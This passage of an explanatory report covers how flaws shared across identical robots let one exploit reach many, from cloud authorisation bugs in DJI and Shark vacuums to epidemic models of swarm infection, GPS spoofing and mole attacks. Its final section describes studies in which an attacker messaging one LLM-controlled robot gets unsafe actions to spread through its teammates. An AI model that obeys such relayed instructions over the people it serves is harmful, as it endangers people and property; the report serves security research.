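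The drone maker DJI did give its Romo vacuums separate credentials. In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his own Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that identified him as its owner. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, giving him access to live cameras, microphones and floor plans. According to DroneXL (2026), the message server did not restrict which vacuums' messages each user could read, so anyone with a valid token for one vacuum could read the traffic of all of them.

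Azdoufal did not need an exploit for the vacuums themselves, so different firmware on each would not have kept him out. The evidence of access is fairly strong, since the server was already sending him data from other people's machines. He checked his access by using a serial number to find a journalist's vacuum and view its status and map of the home. DJI issued patches on 8 and 10 February, but TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that it had not yet fixed everything.

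The Shark case was similar but far larger. Tom's Hardware explains that each vacuum has its own digital certificate for connecting to SharkNinja's service on Amazon's cloud, but the company had not restricted each certificate to its own vacuum. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from the first to control the second. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes a penetration tester who called this a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The server correctly checked which vacuum was connecting, but not what that vacuum had permission to do.

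To see how many other vacuums might be affected, tokay0 watched one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours. More than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers appeared, and about 674,000 of the machines gave a response linked to the command feature the attack used. This suggests those vacuums had the feature, but does not prove the attack would have worked on each of them. The researcher tested the attack on two vacuums, and Modern Robotics stresses that nobody hacked 674,000.

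SharkNinja received the report on 1 March 2026 and acknowledged it that month, but had not fixed the flaw when tokay0 published it on 13 July, according to CyberInsider (2026). The company fixed it on 20 July, entirely on the cloud side, so owners did not have to install anything. It later told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026).

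The broadest claim about a cloud service comes from *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk Qu, Xu and Xiao gave in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. They said that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management services let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. This claim is also the hardest to check, because the talk's summary does not give the number of robots they tried or the exact flaw. It is therefore unclear whether Laflamme later found the same one.

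Their public demonstrations involved individual robots. heise online's *39C3* describes a robot with altered firmware that punched a test dummy when it heard a codeword. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* recounts how Qu also took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the journalist swinging its fist. These demonstrations leave little doubt that the team could control a G1, but that it could control "any G1" remains an inference from how the cloud service worked. The inference is reasonable because DJI's server had the same kind of flaw, which affected thousands of vacuums.

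A flaw can also be present in every copy of a robot without giving an attacker a route from one to the next. Three Spanish researchers found that anyone connected to the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, could open its control page without a password, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. Modern Robotics reports that INCIBE published the flaws with no fix available. An attacker would have to get within Wi-Fi range of each robot and repeat the attack. That is still serious for several robots patrolling together, but there is no common server through which someone could reach Vision 60s in other countries.

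Attackers may also be able to compromise a fleet through its update system. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers four models and three whole series of robot vacuum. All of them had a built-in cryptographic key and accepted software without checking that it was genuine, so an attacker could send them malicious updates. The advisory gives a corrected version for each product. As with Unitree's dogs and humanoids, robots sold under different model names shared the same flaws.

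### How many known flaws are reachable and fixed

Six cases cannot show how common such flaws are, especially since researchers choose robots they can get. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that they concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. More expensive brands may be better protected. heise online reports that the Skynet team contrasted Unitree, which had only begun to build a dedicated security team in 2025, with Boston Dynamics, which had published detailed security plans for its robot dog, Spot.

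A broader picture comes from an open database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched on 2 December 2026. It collects publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics gives the first results, which cover records up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
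| An attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robot flaws usable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

On these figures, an attacker with a working exploit can often reach other robots. An attacker can use about two thirds of the robot flaws without a password or a mistake by the owner. A worm requires flaws of this kind, but it also needs the robots it infects to be able to send the attack on. Half of the robot flaws have no confirmed fix, compared with a tenth of those in AI software, though some manufacturers may have fixed flaws without announcing it.

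The database counts each flaw once, whether it affects a one-off research machine or 674,000 vacuums. It contains only flaws that people have looked for and published, so it may over-represent those that work over a network, which are easier to study from a desk. The security company VicOne, which has an interest in the subject, helped to build the database, and CTFtime lists VicOne's researchers as the organisers of the related Robotic Hacking Village. The physical safety rating is the group's own judgement and is not based on recorded accidents.

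### From fleets to swarms

None of these reports describes a confirmed malicious outbreak among robots. AHA! rated the exploitation of UniPwn as "PoC" (proof of concept), meaning a working demonstration existed. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) shows that the Bluetooth flaw in UniBLEed was not on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. OffSeq knew of no attacks using the newer Go2 flaw on the day it was published, and Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw. Ransomware for robots has existed since 2018, when IOActive infected two SoftBank models as a demonstration.

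One security company, Rescana, does claim "active exploitation" of the two G1 flaws in the headline of its *Critical Active Exploitation Alert*. The other reports on UniBLEed do not support this, and a headline alone does not establish that an attack took place. Still, the lack of confirmed attacks is only moderately reassuring, because few owners would know how to inspect a robot for malware, and an attacker who wanted to spy through its cameras would have good reason to leave it working normally.

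The cases are strong evidence for the first part of the argument about identical robots, that one person can study one machine and find an exploit that works on many. Laflamme needed three months for his first G1 and less time for the second. The cases are weaker evidence about swarms. In four of the six, the attacker reached the rest of the fleet through a manufacturer's cloud service or message server, and a swarm that coordinates only through local communication might not use either during a mission. The survey drones would be safe from an attack like the one on the Romo if they never connected to a common server.

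In other ways a swarm would be an easier target. The survey drones stay within radio range of their neighbours throughout the mission, while most G1s are nowhere near another G1. IOActive's testers could operate the exoskeleton over Bluetooth from up to 70 metres away, and a drone's radio normally reaches much further. The drones also depend on one another's messages, so their owner cannot follow Mayoral-Vilches's advice to people with Unitree robots, which was to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated network.

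A swarm might also be slower to repair. SharkNinja protected every vacuum at once by changing its cloud service, and Unitree made a similar change to stop people from collecting the keys of strangers' G1s. But the UniPwn flaw was in the robots themselves, so each one needed new firmware. If the survey drones had such a flaw in the program that reads messages from their neighbours, the mapping company could not block the attack from a server. It would have to send new firmware over the channel that loads the drones' software, if they could still receive it, or land all 100 and update them on the ground.

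## How far would an attack spread from one robot to the next?

The way the attack travels determines how many of the mapping company's 100 drones would be lost. One malicious message can reach the whole swarm at once if it is sent over a channel that all the drones listen to. Malware that passes from drone to drone reaches only the next radio at each step, so it takes time to cross the valley, and the company may be able to stop it on the way.

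### A shared channel or the next robot in range

The shared channel could be a manufacturer's server, a common store of data, or the channel that loads the drones' software. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* gives the example of robots that share maps. An attacker who corrupts a stored map can cause navigation errors in every robot that later uses it, and the errors continue after the break-in ends. The losses depend only on how many drones use the channel and how many have the flaw, not on how far apart they are. If the company flew three software variants in equal numbers, an exploit for one of them would compromise about 33 drones.

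Malware can also spread quickly if every infected device can contact every other one, as on the internet. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* analyses a worm that scans at random for N identical computers. The time it needs to spread widely grows only with the logarithm of N, so 10,000 computers take about twice as long as 100.

Limited radio range slows malware down far more. If 100 drones are spread evenly over a square and each has about 12 others in range, the range is about twice the spacing between drones, and malware needs seven or eight hops to cross from one corner to the opposite one. In a swarm of 10,000 drones with the same spacing, it would need more than 70 hops and take about ten times as long, which leaves more time to warn or isolate the drones on the far side.

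### When an outbreak grows

Whether the malware gets that far is a question for epidemiology. The usual starting point is a contact graph, in which each robot is a point and a line joins any two robots in radio range. (The same graph could describe malicious instructions passing between robots' AI planners.) *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* proposes a model of this kind for fleets. An infected robot infects each healthy neighbour at a rate β. If a healthy robot has m infected neighbours, its chance of infection during a short time Δt is

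P = 1 − (1 − βΔt)^m

If β is 0.1 per second, a drone with three infected neighbours has a 27 per cent chance of infection each second. The survey attributes a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 attempts per second to UniPwn, the Bluetooth exploit for Unitree robots. Makris and Finisterre reported no test of spread between robots, so that range cannot be a measured rate of spread.

Infected robots in this model never stop attacking, so every robot with any chain of links to the first one eventually falls. An outbreak can fail only if something removes infected robots. They might crash, or the company might patch or isolate them. Adding a removal rate γ gives the SIR model, named after its three groups: susceptible, infected and removed. An infected robot with k neighbours infects each of them before its own removal with probability β/(β + γ). At the start of an outbreak it therefore infects, on average,

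R₀ = kβ / (β + γ)

others. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, which studies SIR epidemics on networks of any shape, calls this the basic reproductive number. Below 1, each infection leads to fewer than one new infection and the outbreak dies out. Above 1, it can grow. Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *Internet malware propagation*, derive a threshold of the same kind for internet-connected devices, including some that carry the malware but do not yet pass it on.

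For drones with 12 neighbours and β at 0.1 per second, R₀ falls below 1 only if the company removes an infected drone within 0.9 seconds on average. If the exploit takes a minute per neighbour, the limit rises to about 5.5 seconds. A somewhat slower response might still work, because nearby drones share many neighbours and an infected drone wastes attempts on drones that already have the malware. Even so, no human operator could react in time, so isolation would have to be automatic.

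Removal also has to last. *Research on resilience model of UAV swarm based on complex network dynamics* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) models a swarm of identical surveillance drones in which a recovered drone is immediately susceptible again. The model describes the spread of falsified information, but a drone that restarts with the same flawed firmware can also be reinfected. It works normally until a neighbour infects it again, so an outbreak above the threshold can continue for as long as the swarm flies.

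*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* also proposes goals for future research on containing such an outbreak. Defenders should limit the spread to one additional robot within 30 seconds of the first compromise, detect at least 90 per cent of coordinated attacks, and isolate the affected part of the network within ten seconds of detection. These figures are not test results.

The conditions attached to them look too loose for a dense swarm. The survey requires detection within 1/β, the average time an infected robot needs to infect one particular neighbour. If β is 0.1 per second, that is ten seconds, and in that time a drone with 12 neighbours would directly infect seven or eight of them. If containment took the full 30 seconds, the exploit would have to need nearly six minutes per neighbour before the company could expect to lose no more than one additional drone. Detection within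 1/β would make sense for malware that attacks one neighbour at a time, but in the survey's equation, an infected robot can attack all its neighbours at once.

### Isolation and replacement drones

A drone survey can succeed even if some drones are infected, so the number of infected drones matters less than the area the others can cover. *Analyzing the viability of UAV missions facing cyber attacks* (Soikkeli, Perner and Lupu, 2021) models this for a team of drones that survey a wildfire and share a communication network. It uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between states as events occur, to follow an attack in stages along the links between drones and estimate how the survey performs over time. Planners can vary the attack speed and the defences in the model, before take-off or during the mission, to decide whether to continue.

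CONCORDIA's *Cyber-attack impacts on multi-UAV missions*, a summary by two of the researchers, says the outcome of an attack depends on how quickly it spreads, how quickly the team contains it and how quickly replacement drones arrive. Repair rarely helps, because batteries keep flights short. Replacements can restore the lost capacity, but they may not restore enough if the attack spreads fast. The team can contain the attack by cutting links or removing compromised drones, and it needs fewer replacements if it does so early. Soikkeli and Lupu argue that people can't predict the outcome by intuition.

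A rough calculation for the flooded valley shows why timing matters. If each infected drone needs a minute to infect another, the number of infected drones can at most double every minute. The company has ten spares.

| Isolation complete after | Drones infected, at most | Drones flying after ten spares join |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 8 | 102 |
| 5 minutes | 32 | 78 |
| 6 minutes | 64 | 46 |

The survey needs 51 drones to finish, so in the worst case, whether it fails depends on what happens in the sixth minute. Ghosh and Kumar found a similar effect when they fitted their model to data on Windows malware. The number of infections an intervention prevented fell exponentially with delay.

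The table also assumes that the spares stay uninfected. They have the same flaw, so if one infected drone is still on the network when they arrive, they become new targets. The company would have to finish isolating the infected drones first, or load the spares with a different software variant. In the doctoral thesis *Improving resilience to cyber-attacks by analysing system output impacts and costs* (2022), Soikkeli found that backups that differ from the original can be effective against attacks, although the owner has to weigh the savings against higher maintenance costs.

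### Three variants and 12 neighbours

Mixing variants within the swarm slows an outbreak by leaving the malware fewer targets. If three variants are equally common and the company mixes them at random, a drone with 12 neighbours has about four that run the same variant. An exploit for that variant won't work on the other eight. The malware can still cross the valley, but only if the drones running that variant form an unbroken chain.

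Mathematicians study this problem as continuum percolation. They scatter points at random over an infinite plane and link any two that lie within a fixed distance. When the average number of links per point is low, the points form separate, finite clusters. Above a critical average, one cluster is infinite. *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest* (2012), which applies the theory to flying between trees, notes that nobody knows the exact threshold. Rigorous analysis puts it between 2.184 and 10.558, and numerical calculations put it between 4.508 and 4.515 with 99.99 per cent confidence.

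Each variant is a random third of the randomly scattered drones, so its drones are also randomly scattered and the threshold of 4.5 neighbours applies to each variant separately. Four matching neighbours is just below that threshold, so in a very large swarm the exploit would stay on the island of matching drones where it started.

The threshold is well above 1, the critical value of R₀, because nearby drones have so many neighbours in common. *Spatial Networks* (2010), a review, gives a formula for the threshold in d dimensions that researchers fitted to numerical results:

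k_c = 1 + 11.78 / d^1.74

This gives a threshold of about 4.5 matching neighbours for a plane but only 2.7 for three-dimensional space. Survey drones that all fly at one height are close to the flat case. In a swarm flying at many heights, such as one inspecting a tower, four matching neighbours would be more than enough for the exploit to spread.

The number of variants needed also rises with the number of neighbours:

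| Equally common variants | Matching neighbours out of 12 | Out of 20 | Out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

In two dimensions, three variants are enough for 12 neighbours, five for 20 and seven for 30. A more powerful radio helps the drones coordinate, but the company then has to maintain more variants for the same protection.

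Even in the flat case, three variants are probably too few to rely on. The threshold describes an unlimited plane, but each variant in this swarm has only about 33 drones, and a single island could hold many of them. The drones also keep their distance, so they are more evenly spaced than random points. Evenly spaced points tend to form a connected network with fewer neighbours each, because fewer of their links fall within tight clumps, so four matching neighbours might be enough for the malware to cross the valley.

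### How the islands join up again

Islands exist only for as long as the drones stay where they are. A drone that finishes one patch and flies to another can carry an infection from its old neighbours to new ones. *On the Performance Evaluation of Encounter-based Worm Interactions Based on Node Characteristics* (2007) simulated worms that pass between 1,000 mobile devices when they meet. Any two particular devices met only once every 46 hours on average. The paper gives the average time for a message to reach every device as

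(2 ln N + 0.5772) / (Nβ)

where β is now the rate at which a given pair meets. For those 1,000 devices the answer is about 40 minutes. For the 33 drones of one variant, if each pair came into range once an hour, it would be about a quarter of an hour. The formula assumes that every meeting passes on the infection and that nobody removes any drone, so it gives something close to the worst case.

According to *Diffusion of Information in Robot Swarms* (2011), the number of robots that a moving robot can contact depends on its speed, its radio range and how many robots share the area. If the robots move enough, their positions may hardly affect the spread. *What Can Robots Teach Us About The COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2022) used 100 simulated robots, which moved at random in a square and infected one another at close range, to imitate the SIR equations, which ignore location.

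An attack can also spread between vulnerable drones that are out of range of each other if other drones forward it. Survey drones pass on lists of the patches of ground they have finished, so information travels well beyond the range of the drone that sent it. If the harmful part of a message survives forwarding, a drone that is immune to the exploit can still deliver it to a vulnerable one. One relay roughly doubles the reach, which covers four times the area and raises the number of matching targets from four to about 16.

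An attacker with more than one exploit has less need for movement or relays. Exploits for two of the three variants would give an infected drone eight targets instead of four, well above the threshold. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, malware that compromises a device running an unfamiliar software package can exploit that package's weakness from then on. Its chance of success against an unfamiliar package is based on severity scores and is at most 0.5. If that chance were 0.4, an infected drone that tried all eight neighbours running other variants would compromise at least one 98 per cent of the time.

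That is too pessimistic for most real malware. A severity score measures how bad a vulnerability is, not how likely an attack on it is to work, and a small program on a drone usually can't develop an exploit for unfamiliar software. The attacker would more likely prepare several exploits beforehand, and AI tools have made that quicker.

### Arranging variants and links

If the company mixes its variants at random, some drones will have many matching neighbours. Assigning the variants deliberately could avoid this. In *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, O'Donnell and Sethu (2004) treated the choice as graph colouring, in which each software package is a colour and linked computers should have different colours. Their distributed algorithms need no central planner, which would suit a swarm. They simulated the algorithms on a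 network built from e-mail traffic at their university. Algorithms that combined several assignment strategies tolerated attacks better than any single strategy.

O'Donnell and Sethu (2005) later measured how much software variety helps, using a map of internet routes and a randomly generated network. Even distributing different software at random raised the epidemic threshold, meaning that malware had to be more infectious to spread. Planning where each type went raised it further. A random mix would therefore be a reasonable start for the mapping company, which could improve on it by planning which robots run which software.

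An attacker can also target the process that assigns software variants. O'Donnell's *Security through network-wide diversity assignment* describes a trade-off between how well a colouring algorithm separates matching software and how well it withstands attack, and suggests that computers use a mixture of these algorithms. In a swarm, a compromised drone might misreport which variant it runs, leading its neighbours to choose software that matches its own.

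Three variants are also too few to keep all matching drones out of range of one another. Wherever four drones are all within range of one another, at least two must run the same variant, and such groups are common when each drone has 12 neighbours. Even a good arrangement at take-off would not last, because the drones move. To restore it, the company would have to change the drones' software in flight, which would require keeping open a channel that an attacker might also use.

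Zhang and colleagues changed the links between devices instead of moving the software. Their method first cuts every link between devices that run the same package. Depending on the network, it then either cuts more links or adds new ones, choosing the changes that leave the least dangerous attack paths. They tested it on networks of about 1,000 devices with three to seven packages, averaging 100 runs for each result. Overall, it did better at containing infections while keeping healthy devices connected than leaving the links alone, adding links at random or reshuffling the software.

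The best number of links to cut depended on the network's density. In a dense network taken from Facebook, the best balance came from cutting another 60 per cent of the links that remained after the first step. In a less dense e-mail network, the figure was 40 per cent. In a sparse network of internet routes, the best balance came from adding as many links as the first step had removed.

The same treatment would remove most of the links in a dense drone swarm. A drone with 12 neighbours would lose four links to matching drones and then about five of the other eight, leaving it three neighbours to coordinate with. The simulation measured whether devices stayed connected, but not whether robots could still share out work or avoid collisions. It also relied on regional coordinators to rank the links and on a detector that caught infected devices with a probability of 0.95. A swarm without a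 central controller has no such coordinators, and that detection rate would be hard to match on a cheap drone.

Cutting a link also protects radios less than it protects computers joined by a cable. The simulation treats two devices in radio range as unlinked if they don't share a secret key. But a real drone still receives its neighbour's signal and has to process part of it before it can reject the message. If the flaw is in the code that runs before the key check, the malware can cross a link that the company believes it has cut.

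## Can an attacker misuse the rules or AI model that all the robots share?

An attacker can sometimes steer a swarm without breaking into any of its robots. Suppose the survey drones move away from anything that comes within ten metres. Someone who flies their own drone at the edge of the group can push the nearest members aside, and those push their neighbours. The attacker needs no key or malware, because every drone is doing what its programmers intended.

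Li and colleagues count flaws in the swarm's algorithm as a second weakness, separate from identical software. The two overlap because the robots run the algorithm as code. If the programmers forgot to make the drones check for obstacles on one side, the mistake is in the code, and another team implementing the same algorithm might not repeat it. But if the algorithm ranks keeping formation above avoiding obstacles, every correct version of the program has that weakness. Compiling the code differently doesn't remove either kind of flaw.

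Widely used software contains many such mistakes. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) reports that AI agents found 105 previously unknown logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source drone autopilots, and that people then verified all of them. Eight involved safeguards that the autopilot did not apply properly, such as limits on where a drone may fly. Logic flaws like these do not directly crash the program, so testing tools that look for crashes miss them.

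### An intruder that never touches a drone

*SwarmFlawFinder* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that adds attack drones to a simulated mission and varies their starting positions and behaviour. An attack drone might chase one member of the swarm or fly between two members, but it never rams them. A mission fails if it takes more than twice as long as usual, or if one of the swarm's own drones hits an obstacle or another member. The tool tested four algorithms for 24 hours each.

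| Algorithm | Mission | Drones | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | Fly in formation to a destination | 4 | A drone far from the group flies straight back to it, even if a wall is in the way |
| SocraticSwarm | Search an area, with drones bidding for tasks | 8 | The swarm waits indefinitely for a crashed drone to finish its task |
| Sciadro | Search for scattered targets | 10 | Drones react so weakly to nearby objects that one intruder can slow the whole swarm |
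| Pietro's algorithm | Search and rescue | 15 | A drone avoiding one obstacle chooses a new path without checking it for others |

The tool found 42 flaws, and the algorithms' developers acknowledged all of them. Each flaw is a different way to fail, and several can come from one mistake. For example, Adaptive Swarm failed in 1,554 simulated missions in 20 different ways, which had only six root causes.

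Many of the repairs were small. Changing six lines of code stopped stray drones from flying into walls, and changing ten stopped SocraticSwarm from waiting for crashed drones. Uniformity helps here because an owner can load the same correction onto every drone. But corrections can interfere with each other. In Adaptive Swarm, one made the drones wait for slower members and another made them avoid obstacles more actively, and together they often left the swarm stuck. With all the corrections, failed missions fell to 104, and after further tuning the tool found no failures in 24 hours. Randomness was not a simple remedy either, since Jung and colleagues fixed a similar flaw in two algorithms by adding it to Sciadro and removing it from Pietro's.

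Four algorithms are too few to show how common these flaws are. The researchers began with 46 whose code was available, but only 26 ran, and only four of those had drones that cooperated and could react to an intruder. The results also depend on the scenario. When the researchers removed a moving obstacle from Adaptive Swarm's mission, four of the 20 failures disappeared. Still, all four algorithms had flaws that an outsider could use without access to any drone in the swarm. *RSFuzz* (2024) also uses attack drones that interfere without contact, and chooses its tests by measuring how closely the swarm follows its expected behaviour.

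### One false position

An attacker can feed false information to one member instead of flying an intruder. *SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) simulated an attacker who sends false GPS signals to a single drone. That drone misjudges its position by a few metres and sends this false position to its neighbours. Each neighbour decides where to fly by balancing the need to reach the destination, keep clear of nearby objects and stay close to the group. If the false position makes the group seem to be drifting apart, a neighbour may turn to close the gap and hit an obstacle it would otherwise have missed.

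The attack is hard to trace because the drone that crashes has accurate GPS and working software, while the drone that caused the crash keeps flying. The drone that caused the crash also reports the same false position to the rest of the swarm, so defences that look for contradictory messages don't detect it.

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) tested two algorithms. The Vicsek algorithm, which other researchers had already flown on 30 real drones, is good at keeping a formation. The Olfati-Saber algorithm is meant for exploring among obstacles. The false positions were off by 5 or 10 metres, which most detection methods ignore because ordinary GPS errors can be as large. Each figure below is the percentage of 100 simulated missions in which the paper's tool found a way to make another drone crash or stop making progress. No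 mission had a collision without an attack.

| Drones | GPS error | Vicsek, original tool | Vicsek, improved tool | Olfati-Saber, improved tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 21% | 28% | 61% |
| 5 | 10 m | 49% | 49% | 75% |
| 10 | 5 m | 36% | 42% | 87% |
| 10 | 10 m | 59% | 65% | 99% |
| 15 | 5 m | 54% | 83% | 97% |
| 15 | 10 m | 74% | 94% | 100% |

The original tool found no attacks on the Olfati-Saber algorithm because it tested the wrong pairs of drones. The improved version found attacks in 86.5 per cent of missions on average. A buyer who saw only the first result could have wrongly concluded that the algorithm was safe. Any company that changes its algorithm to escape a known attack runs the same risk, because the new algorithm may look safer only because existing tools can't find its weaknesses.

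The two algorithms failed in different ways. Vicsek puts formation ahead of avoiding collisions, and its drones hit the obstacle. Olfati-Saber puts avoiding collisions first, but its drones hit each other when one stopped in front of an obstacle or their paths crossed. An attacker would therefore probably have to redesign an attack on one algorithm to use it against the other. That would help a company that could run both, but drones following different rules would still have to fly safely together.

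The percentages do not measure the chance that an attack would work outdoors. The simulated attacker knows the algorithm, the route and the obstacle's position, and the tool can try many attacks on the same mission. Yao and colleagues had no GPS transmitter, so they altered the readings in software, and they left out wind. They also tested the two algorithms on different courses, one with a single obstacle and the other with 14, so the table does not show which algorithm is safer.

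Larger swarms did worse, but they were also more crowded, because the drones started within the same 50-metre range whether there were five or 15. Survey drones spread over a valley would have more room to avoid one another. Still, the table contains no evidence that adding drones weakens this kind of attack.

There is some evidence from real drones. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes Raven, a tool that its developers tested in two simulators and on very small drones called Crazyflies. A single false message could push robots off course or make them collide. The tests revealed five design flaws in ORCA and GLAS, two algorithms that robots use to avoid one another.

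### Moles in an anonymous swarm

If the members of a swarm have no individual identities, an attacker may be able to add their own robots. *Exploiting Robotic Swarm Characteristics for Adversarial Subversion in Coverage Tasks* (Sanghvi, Nagavalli and Sycara, 2017) calls such intruders moles. It considers a surveillance swarm that tries to watch every part of an area. The moles communicate exactly as the members do and position themselves so that the swarm does not notice the gaps in its coverage.

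Each member looks for gaps by working out which ground is closer to it than to any other robot. If some of that ground is beyond the range of its sensors, nobody is watching it. When a mole arrives, the member assumes that the mole is watching everything on the mole's side of the midpoint between them. The angle over which one mole can hide a gap is

A = 2 arccos(d / 2r)

where d is the distance to the mole and r is the range of the sensors. If the sensors reach 30 metres and the mole is 20 metres away, it covers 141 degrees. A mole at the limit of the range covers 120 degrees, and a closer one always covers less than 180. Two moles can therefore never deceive a robot that is alone, but three always can. A robot with a genuine neighbour in range already has at least 120 degrees covered, so two moles are enough for the rest.

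Sanghvi and colleagues compared five methods of placing moles, with 500 simulated trials each, in swarms of 10 to 100 robots. In the hardest setting, about 54 robots were next to a gap, and the best method needed about 21 fewer moles than random placement. Finding the positions took less than two minutes. The simulations used a snapshot of the swarm and included no defences. Sanghvi (2017) extended the attack to a moving swarm in a master's thesis of the same title.

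In the flooded valley, a mole could mark patches as finished without photographing them. This would leave holes in the map like those left by a drone with a broken camera, except that the attacker could choose where they were.

Unlike an exploit for a shared program, a mole attack takes more resources as the swarm grows, because the attacker has to supply every mole and a larger swarm usually has more gaps to hide. The attack works only if the swarm accepts the moles' messages. A secret key could keep the moles out, unless all the drones shared it and the attacker had already stolen it.

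### Robots that take instructions in words

Some robots now plan their actions with a large language model, an AI system that works with ordinary text. They may also coordinate by sending each other sentences, which gives an attacker another way to mislead them. Robots of the same make may share a model as well as firmware. Unitree's technical staff told researchers that the Go2 Air robot dogs sold in China use Qwen3, a Chinese-made language model.

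In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (May 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues simulated teams in which a language model directed each robot. The attacker could talk to only one robot and could not change its software. In three separate tasks, the robots patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital and escorted dangerous cargo. The attacker tried to make them leave their zones, film private areas or mishandle the cargo. The researchers repeated the tests with different models, but all the robots in a team used the same one.

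They scored each attack from 0 to 1 on three measures. Obedience is the share of the attacker's accepted messages that made the first robot do something unsafe. Infectiousness measures how much unsafe behaviour the other robots then showed, and gives more weight to behaviour that spread through several robots. Stealthiness is

S = M / (A + M)

where A is the number of messages from the attacker and M is the number the robots sent one another. This is a poor guide to whether anyone would notice the attack. If an attacker sends five messages and the robots exchange 15, the score is 0.75. If the robots exchange 30, it rises to 0.86, although a person reading the messages would have more evidence of the attack.

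Across the three tasks and three main models, obedience ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 and infectiousness from 0.52 to 0.90. The fastest attack took three rounds on average. Of 832 unsafe events, 61.5 per cent followed a message that another robot had forwarded, and 10.3 per cent came after at least five hops.

The only defence in these tests, a set of safety rules in each robot's starting instructions, did not stop the spread, even when a model was good at refusing unsafe requests. In the warehouse, GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models tested there, got a perfect score for resisting unsafe requests but still scored 0.77 for obedience and 0.62 for infectiousness.

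In August, the same team suggested an explanation in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a robot may refuse a stranger's request but then accept the same claim as a progress report from a teammate. Robots that share one model are likely to make this mistake in similar situations. A survey drone might ignore a stranger's claim that the eastern bank was finished, but accept it from another drone.

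The August study also compared ways of organising a team. Six robot dogs and three drones patrolled a warehouse, with safety rules in their instructions. Huang and colleagues scored unsafe actions as a share of those possible, giving more weight to violations that took several steps, so a score can exceed 1. When a central planner proposed a plan and the robots then discussed it, an outside attacker scored between 0.69 and 0.98, depending on the model. When the planner made the final decisions and the robots could only give it feedback, the range was 0.07 to 0.20.

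A central planner therefore seems to filter out many false claims, but it brings back the single point of failure that swarms are supposed to avoid. Teams with no planner had the highest average score, 0.895, but they carried out different tasks from the other teams, which may explain part of the difference.

Huang and colleagues also tested a defence that checks each claim for supporting evidence and attaches a warning if it finds none. It reduced the rate of violations from 70.0 to 36.6 per cent, so more than half of the violations remained. It helped least when the attacker already controlled a member of the patrol team, reducing the rate from 66.7 to 54.2 per cent. They tested the defence with only one model, Qwen3, and pooled only three runs for each setting.

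Both studies simulated teams of three to nine robots, which were far more capable than the simple machines in most definitions of a swarm. The results are therefore better evidence about small teams of expensive robots than about 100 cheap drones, although a cheap drone could have the same problem if it consulted a language model over the internet.

### How much would a second model help?

The August study used the same attack procedure on three models, and the results differed widely. The scores are again for unsafe actions.

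| Task and attacker | Safety rules | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse patrol, outsider | Yes | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Warehouse patrol, outsider | No | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Cargo escort, outsider | Yes | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Air and ground patrol, insider | Yes | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Air and ground patrol, insider | No | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

(The insider's team discussed a plan from a central planner.)

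No model was safest in every task. GPT-4o did best in the warehouse but much worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo in the cargo escort. In both patrol tasks, GPT-4o lost its advantage when the researchers removed the safety rules, which suggests that it had followed those rules better and was not naturally harder to deceive. A company that switched models without testing them on its own task could end up with a more vulnerable swarm.

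These scores measure how well an attack procedure worked on each model separately, so they don't show whether a message that fooled one model would also have fooled the others, which is what matters in a mixed team. The earlier research on AI agents that review code found that models from different developers can share weaknesses.

The survey drones' image model has the same problem. An attacker might paint a roof so that no copy of the model recognises a flooded house, however the company compiled it. Suppose the company gives half the drones a separately trained model, and a pattern designed for the first model has a 60 per cent chance of fooling the second. The pattern would then fool 80 of the 100 drones on average, with a 60 per cent chance of fooling them all.

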